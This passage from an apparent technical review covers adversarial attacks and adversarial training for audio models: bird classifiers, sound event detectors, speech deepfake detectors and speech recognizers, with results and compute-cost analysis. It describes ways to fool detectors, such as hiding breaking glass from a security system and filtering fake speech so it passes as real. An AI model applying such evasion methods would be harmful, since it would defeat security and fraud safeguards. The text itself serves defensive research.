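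Training on output attacks also made the prototypes more stable. Under an attack at ε = 0.1 that tried to make a clip resemble a randomly chosen prototype, a combined measure of accuracy and resistance to that change rose from 0.27 to 0.65. An expert could therefore trust the displayed explanations somewhat more, at least under this attack.

### Several labels at once and rare classes

A keyword spotter chooses one label, so an attack succeeds when any wrong word scores higher than the right one. A bird classifier decides separately whether each species is present, so an attacker can make it miss one bird, report another that isn't there, or both, without changing the other labels. If researchers counted a clip as robust only when all 132 decisions stayed correct under attack, almost no clip would pass, so they use ranking scores such as cmAP instead.

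*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (Su, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents precise attacks on detectors that mark when each sound starts and stops. The attacks use a loss term that penalizes changes to any output outside the chosen sound and time. On a Transformer detector, they changed 91.8% of the targeted outputs and only 0.7% of the others. A burglar might use this to hide the sound of breaking glass from a security system without causing suspicious errors elsewhere. However, the perturbations had an SNR of 13.6 decibels, so a listener would probably hear them.

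Having many labels also changes what an ordinary attack does. With cross-entropy on each label, the gradient with respect to a label's raw score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the species is present and 0 if not. Suppose one species is present and has p = 0.9, and the other 131 are absent and each have p = 0.02. The present species contributes 0.1 to the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the absent species together contribute 2.62. The attack will therefore mostly create false detections, and adversarial training will mostly train the model to avoid them.

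Heinrich and colleagues use an asymmetric loss, which gives little weight to absent species that the model already rates as improbable. This puts more weight on the species that are present and on absent ones with higher predicted probabilities. Their test attack maximizes the same loss, so it may miss ways to turn an improbable species into a false detection. An attacker could instead use a loss that weights all labels equally, which could lower the robust scores.

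Class sizes are also very uneven. BirdSet caps training recordings at 500 per species but sets no minimum. Since cmAP counts every species equally, improvements on rare birds can raise it while the model gets worse on common ones. For ConvNeXt in the High Sierra Nevada, training on output attacks raised cmAP from 0.46 to 0.47, but the share of clips whose top-ranked species was actually present fell from 61% to 53%. In Hawaii, that share fell from 38% to 33%, though the average across all seven places barely changed. The study does not report robust scores for individual species, so it is unclear whether rare birds received less protection.

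### Why adversarial training might help in new conditions

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small details of its input. This could help when a different microphone or a longer distance to the bird slightly changes many frequency bands. If the model has learned to rely on stronger features of the call, the training could also help with changes much larger than ε, such as wind or a second bird.

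The results fit this explanation only loosely. Places estimated to differ more from the training data tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for embedding attacks and 0.43 for output attacks. But with only seven places, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.43 about one time in three, and one at least as strong as 0.75 slightly more than 5% of the time.

The tuning results raise a bigger doubt. On the Pennsylvania recordings, training on output attacks raised ConvNeXt's cmAP from 0.47 to 0.53 at ε = 0.001 and to 0.56 at ε = 0.1. AudioProtoPNet's cmAP rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and 0.59, respectively. A perturbation of 0.001 changes a band's energy by roughly 0.3%, far less than any change of microphone would, but it gave about two thirds of the gain seen at ε = 0.1.

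Much of the improvement may therefore come from the weight changes or the extra training term rather than the adversarial inputs. Heinrich and colleagues did not test the weight changes alone or replace δ with random noise of the same size. Sun and colleagues used a random-sign control in their 2018 speech experiments and showed that the direction of the perturbation mattered. The bird study needs the same control before anyone can credit its gains to adversarial examples.

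### Deepfake detectors and the random-filter control

Audio deepfake detectors classify recordings as real or synthetic speech. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector misclassifies equal shares of real and fake clips. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, fine-tuned a small detector on three kinds of attack applied directly to the audio. Training used the kinds with the highest recent loss more often and included some clean clips. The average equal error rate (EER) under white-box attack fell from 78.7% to 12.5%, but clean EER rose from 2.3% to 8.8%. They tested only the kinds of attack used in training. Against attacks transferred from a much larger detector, the defended model did worse than the original in eight of nine tests,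 mainly because it already made more errors without an attack.

Alavi (2026), in *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, studied a different attack and included the kind of random control missing from the bird study. The attacker passes fake speech through a short filter, which adds a weighted sum of neighboring samples to each sample:

x′ₜ = xₜ + Σ (over k ≠ 0) vₖ · xₜ₋ₖ

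The filter changes the tone of the speech, like an equalizer, and the same filter can be used for every fake clip. Alavi's training limits Σ vₖ² to an energy budget. For a sound with equal power at all frequencies, a budget of 0.25 allows an SNR as low as 6 decibels, a much larger change than the usual limits on added noise allow.

Training optimized eight filters to mislead the current detector. Four were meant to make fake speech pass as real, and four to make real speech pass as fake. The program applied all eight to both kinds of speech, so the detector could not infer the label from the filter. Training also penalized differences between the detector's internal representations of filtered and unfiltered speech. A control experiment used random filters of the same length and energy, with the same penalty.

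The adaptive test attack trained a new filter against each finished detector for 1,500 steps. The table shows EER averaged over five training runs. The additive-noise defense used one-step adversarial training at 30 decibels.

| Training | Real-world recordings, attacked | Real-world recordings, clean | Unfamiliar audio compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.2% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Random filters | 36.7% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
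| Worst-case filters | 27.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| Additive adversarial noise | 44.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% |

Worst-case filters lowered EER under attack by more than nine points, while random filters hardly helped. In a preregistered comparison over ten runs, EER was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random filters. An earlier preregistered comparison, which gave the worst-case filters a larger energy budget, had found no advantage for them. Longer attacks raised the error rates further, but most of the gap remained.

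Searching for the worst filter did not help with ordinary changes in recording conditions. Both kinds of filter training raised EER on clean real-world recordings relative to the standard detector. On those recordings, training with worst-case filters did about as well as training with random ones in the first five runs and 2.1 points worse in the next five. It also did worse on compressed speech. Detecting fakes is a different task from recognizing birds, but this test was better controlled, and it does not support the idea that worst-case training generally prepares a model for new recording conditions.

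Alavi also found that the choice of checkpoint, the saved version of the model that developers keep, could matter as much as adversarial training. Developers usually keep the version that does best on fakes made by the same systems as those in the training data. Alavi instead chose it using fakes from unfamiliar systems, which usually meant stopping training much earlier. On a further set of unfamiliar fakes, this reduced EER under attack from 47.4% to 18.3% for the standard detector and from 31.7% to 19.5% for one trained on worst-case filters. The standard detector also had a lower clean EER than the filter-trained one, at 5.1% compared with 10.5%. These figures are averages of three runs, and the fakes used for choosing and testing came from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

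Heinrich and colleagues also chose their final bird models using recordings similar to the training data. If they used field recordings to choose the ordinarily trained models instead, some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training might disappear.

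## Training cost for long audio

Many studies of adversarial training for audio train each model only once and leave out useful control models, probably because every run takes a lot of computation. Most of that computation goes to the inner search for adversarial examples, which runs again for every batch of recordings. The search happens only during training, so a defended model transcribes speech as fast as an undefended one, whereas a defense that cleans up the audio adds computation for every recording.

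### Counting the work

Ordinary training runs the model forward once per batch to compute the loss and backward once to compute the gradient. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that training only on examples from a T-step attack therefore takes T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, and more if the model needs extra epochs. Most speech researchers also train on the clean recordings. Ten PGD steps, one update on clean speech and one on attacked speech together take 12 times as much computation as ordinary training.

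Every pass through the model takes more computation when recordings are longer. Ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz contains 160,000 samples, about 50 times the number of values in the small color photographs used in much of the research on adversarial training. Log-mel features reduce the same audio to about 1,000 frames, and wav2vec 2.0 reduces it to about 500 vectors.

A Transformer's self-attention compares every frame with every other, so that part of the work grows with the square of the length. For n frames and a layer of width d, a typical layer needs about

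12 · n · d² + 2 · n² · d

multiplications. The first term covers the learned weights and the second covers the comparisons between frames. The terms are equal when n = 6d. For wav2vec 2.0 Large, where d is 1,024, that happens at about two minutes of audio. At ten seconds, the comparisons add only 8%. Doubling a ten-second recording therefore slightly more than doubles the cost, while doubling a two-minute recording triples it. Cutting long recordings into short segments avoids most of the extra cost.

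A recurrent layer's computation grows in proportion to the length of the audio, but the layer has to process frames in order, which leaves much of a graphics card idle. For a clip of 1,000 frames, 12 forward and 12 backward passes take 24,000 steps that can't run in parallel.

### Measured times

Nafez and colleagues timed their training on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The attacks had ten steps.

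| Training | Whisper-medium, hours per epoch | Whisper-medium, peak memory | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, hours per epoch | wav2vec 2.0 XLSR, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 17.2 GB | 0.14 | 18.1 GB |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 2.91 | 18.9 GB | 1.00 | 18.4 GB |
| TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 21.7 GB | 1.80 | 19.3 GB |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and TransferBreaker took 1.8 times longer than that. Memory use rose much less, because the attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory. TransferBreaker needs somewhat more because it also keeps the frozen public model in memory.

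At these speeds, training Whisper-medium for one epoch on 1,000 hours of speech would take about 14 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, four days with standard adversarial fine-tuning and a week with TransferBreaker. That is slow but feasible, especially with several GPUs.

An earlier paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, reported that adversarially training the small Kaldi recognizer on five hours of speech took about ten days on six older graphics cards, or 1,440 GPU-hours. Training did not converge at a perturbation budget of 0.006. The paper concluded that the method was almost impractical for datasets of around 1,000 hours. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for fine-tuning, since four epochs of standard adversarial fine-tuning on 30 hours of speech took Whisper-medium less than 12 GPU-hours. Newer hardware is unlikely to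 explain the whole gap, and the number of epochs, the number of attack steps and the efficiency of the code probably matter too.

### Why the factor is seven and not twelve

An attack step can take less compute than a training step, although the simple count treats them as equal. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix needs one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights. An attack changes only the audio, so it can skip the weight gradient and do two products instead of three. Ten attack steps then take 20 products and the two updates take 6. Ordinary training takes 3, so the ratio is 26/3, or about 8.7.

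The algorithm published by Nafez and colleagues fits this explanation because it takes the gradient with respect to the perturbation alone, but it is only an inference that their code skips the weight gradients. The next table compares both counts with the measured times, all relative to ordinary fine-tuning. TransferBreaker's attacks need an average of 15 gradients per batch, because they take ten steps and use one model's gradient at each step for half of the batches and two models' gradients for the other half.

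| Training | Simple count | Count without weight gradients in attacks | Measured, Whisper-medium | Measured, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| TransferBreaker | 17 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

The refined count fits TransferBreaker well but is still too high for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Work done once per batch, such as loading audio, would lower the ratio, but enough of it to bring the standard method's ratio from 8.7 down to 7 would also bring TransferBreaker's down to about 10, well below the measured value. Leaving out the clean update would lower the standard method's ratio to 7.7, but the paper describes that method as adding attacked speech to the training data, not replacing the clean speech. The rest of the gap remains unexplained.

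Measured ratios for image classifiers are also lower than the simple count. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, training a classifier of small color photographs took 780 minutes normally and 5,418 minutes with PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9 where the simple count gives 8. The ratio also depends on the number of graphics cards. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), PGD-7 training took roughly six times as long as ordinary training on two cards and about twice as long on eight.

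For very long recordings, the ratio should move back toward 12. The comparisons between frames in self-attention involve no weights, so an attack step can't skip any of that work.

### One-step attacks

Replacing ten PGD steps with one FGSM step would reduce the refined count from 8.7 to 2.7, but the model could suddenly lose robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work if each attack began from a random point within the perturbation budget. They tested the method on small color photographs with ε = 8/255, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. All the models in the table used the same general techniques for speeding up training.

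| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 12.4 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 1.25ε | 12.2 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 2ε | 12.1 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| "Free" training, eight repeats | 20.9 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD-7 | 68.8 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

With the right step size, FGSM was more than five times faster than PGD-7 and about five points less robust, but it failed completely with a larger step. General techniques, such as half-precision arithmetic and a better learning-rate schedule, also sped up PGD training. Earlier researchers had reported that PGD training took almost 5,000 minutes, though they used a different network.

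Newer one-step methods come closer to PGD. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty fast methods using the same network and training settings. On the same kind of photographs, the one-step method LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% after 7,027 seconds. FGSM from a random point averaged 43.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so a single run could easily score well below the average.

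The collapse is hard to notice during training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved an image classifier's weights every 25 batches and found that most of the collapse happened within 75 batches. In one epoch, accuracy under the PGD-10 attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while accuracy on clean images rose. The training loss was nearly the same for the robust and collapsed weights, so minimizing it would do little to move the weights back.

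A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan reset the model to this average whenever the model's accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell too far. No run collapsed when the resets were combined with a training loss that keeps outputs on clean and attacked inputs similar, and this method took roughly half the computation of multi-step training. Without the resets, half of the runs on the same photographs collapsed. The resets did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapsed too.

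These results are for images, and one-step training may work less well on speech. Jati and colleagues found that FGSM training did not protect their speaker recognizer from PGD. A developer who tries one-step training on speech should at least run PGD-10 on held-out recordings after every epoch. For 100 ten-second clips, this would add about 6% to the computation of an ordinary epoch on 30 hours of speech. A check with fewer steps could be misleading, because Pan found that accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the model collapsed.

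### Reusing gradients

"Free" training uses the weight gradients that PGD training discards. Each backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the input, and the program uses them to update the model and the perturbation at the same time. It repeats this m times on the same batch, so the perturbation develops over several steps, and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same.

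With eight repeats, Shafahi and colleagues trained their classifier in 785 minutes, almost exactly as long as ordinary training took. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for a classifier trained with PGD-7. More repeats reduced clean accuracy, from 91.5% with two to 83.9% with ten, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

Free training suits long training runs better than short fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned for only four epochs. Dividing four epochs by eight would leave half an epoch, so the model would never see half of the recordings. Showing it every recording at least once would double the computation. Free training also starts each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one, which may not fit because speech recordings differ in length. A developer would have to crop or pad the perturbation, or start again from random noise.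 Wong and colleagues suggest that the main benefit comes from a nonzero starting point, so random noise might work just as well.

### Attacking fewer batches and storing examples

Another way to save time is to attack only some batches. If a fraction p of the batches includes attacked copies made with K steps, the simple count is

1 + p · (K + 1)

times ordinary training. Kürzinger and colleagues attacked about one batch in forty. With plain FGSM, this would add 5% to the cost, and with PGD-10 it would add about 28%. Their moving-window attack needs more than one gradient per sentence, so it falls somewhere above the FGSM figure. The drawback is that the model gets very little practice against attacks.

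Developers can also make adversarial examples in advance and reuse them. Joshi and colleagues did this for their denoiser, using attacks of up to 200 steps that would have taken months to repeat during training. But stored examples exploit the weaknesses of the model used to make them, and those weaknesses change during training. The denoiser failed against a 500-step adaptive attack.

Stored examples make more sense if the expected attacker has only the public model, because that model never changes. The base-model attack of Nafez and colleagues starts from a zero perturbation and uses frozen weights, so without random changes to the audio it should produce the same perturbation in every epoch. Computing it once per recording instead of in all four epochs would lower the refined count from 8.7 to 3.7 times ordinary training. Storing the attacked copies of 30 hours of speech would take only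 about 3.5 gigabytes. The resulting model would still be weaker against attackers who have a good surrogate or the private model.

Combining both kinds of attack on every batch brought little benefit for the extra training time. When Nafez and colleagues trained Whisper-medium on both a base-model example and a mixed-gradient example at every step, instead of choosing one at random, training time rose from 20.8 to 40.5 hours. WER under the base-model attack fell only from 24.2% to 23.8%.

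Joshi and colleagues expected that training only their denoiser would take fewer epochs, because it is much smaller than the recognizer. Each epoch still takes a lot of computation, however, because every attack step requires a forward and backward pass through both networks.

### Making the pretrained model robust once

A developer with several tasks can spread the cost by making the pretrained model robust before training a classifier for each task. Mousavi and colleagues measured 18.9 GPU-hours for this one-time stage on an RTX 4090 and 0.37 for each task afterward. Full adversarial training took 10.7 GPU-hours per task. For n tasks, the shared approach is cheaper when

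18.9 + 0.37n < 10.7n

which means n > 1.83, so it pays off from the second task.

| Number of tasks | Pretrained model made robust once | Full adversarial training for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 GPU-hours | 10.7 GPU-hours |
| 2 | 19.6 GPU-hours | 21.4 GPU-hours |
| 4 | 20.4 GPU-hours | 42.8 GPU-hours |
| 10 | 22.6 GPU-hours | 107 GPU-hours |

The 0.37 hours cover the step that enlarges the classifier's margin. If they exclude the ordinary training before it, the break-even point is still two tasks as long as that training takes less than about 0.9 hours per task. It probably does, since it only trains a linear classifier and the weights that mix the layers.

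The shared approach reduced average accuracy under attack by almost 13 points on wav2vec 2.0 Large. Its average clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 82.9% compared with 81.6%.

The later stage takes so little time partly because the program stores each recording's representation and trains the classifier on the stored copies for 50 epochs. Training the classifier on attacked speech is slower, because attacks change the audio and the program must run the large model again at every attack step. For a developer with one or two important tasks, full adversarial training is probably worth the extra few hours. The shared approach makes more sense for someone who expects many tasks or can download a model that is already robust.

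### The cost of testing

A thorough test can take as much computation as training. The clean test set of LibriSpeech has about 5.4 hours of speech, so a 500-step attack on all of it requires computing gradients for about 2,700 hours of audio. By the refined count, this takes almost as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training on the full 960-hour corpus, for one model and one perturbation size.

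Joshi and colleagues used a subset of 100 test recordings and describe small subsets like this as common practice. They found no statistically significant difference between the subset and the full test set for their undefended model, but under PGD-7 at ε = 0.001, WER was 25.9% on the subset and 22.4% on the full set. At ε = 0.01, the results were nearly identical (63.6% and 63.5%). Differences of three or four points between defenses tested on 100 recordings may therefore be due to the choice of recordings.

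Tests can be larger than a 500-step attack on 100 recordings, which takes 50,000 gradient computations. Das and Chau ran attacks of up to 2,000 steps on about 1,000 recordings, or up to about two million gradient computations per model. Mousavi and colleagues used complete test sets, with 400 gradient computations per clip.

In classification tests, a clip counts as a failure once any attack changes its label, so researchers can run the longer attacks only on the clips that withstand the shorter ones. Transcription tests have no such stopping point, because a transcript with two wrong words can still get worse.

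Researchers can also save time by generating perturbations on one model and testing all the others on them, but this measures only resistance to transferred attacks.

Nafez and colleagues tested on about four hours of speech per language but reported no error bars, citing the "prohibitive computational cost" of repeating the training and tests for four large models. Repeating everything would have required a lot of compute, but training TransferBreaker twice more on Polish with Whisper-medium would have taken less than two days on one card, at 20.8 hours per run, and would have given a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.
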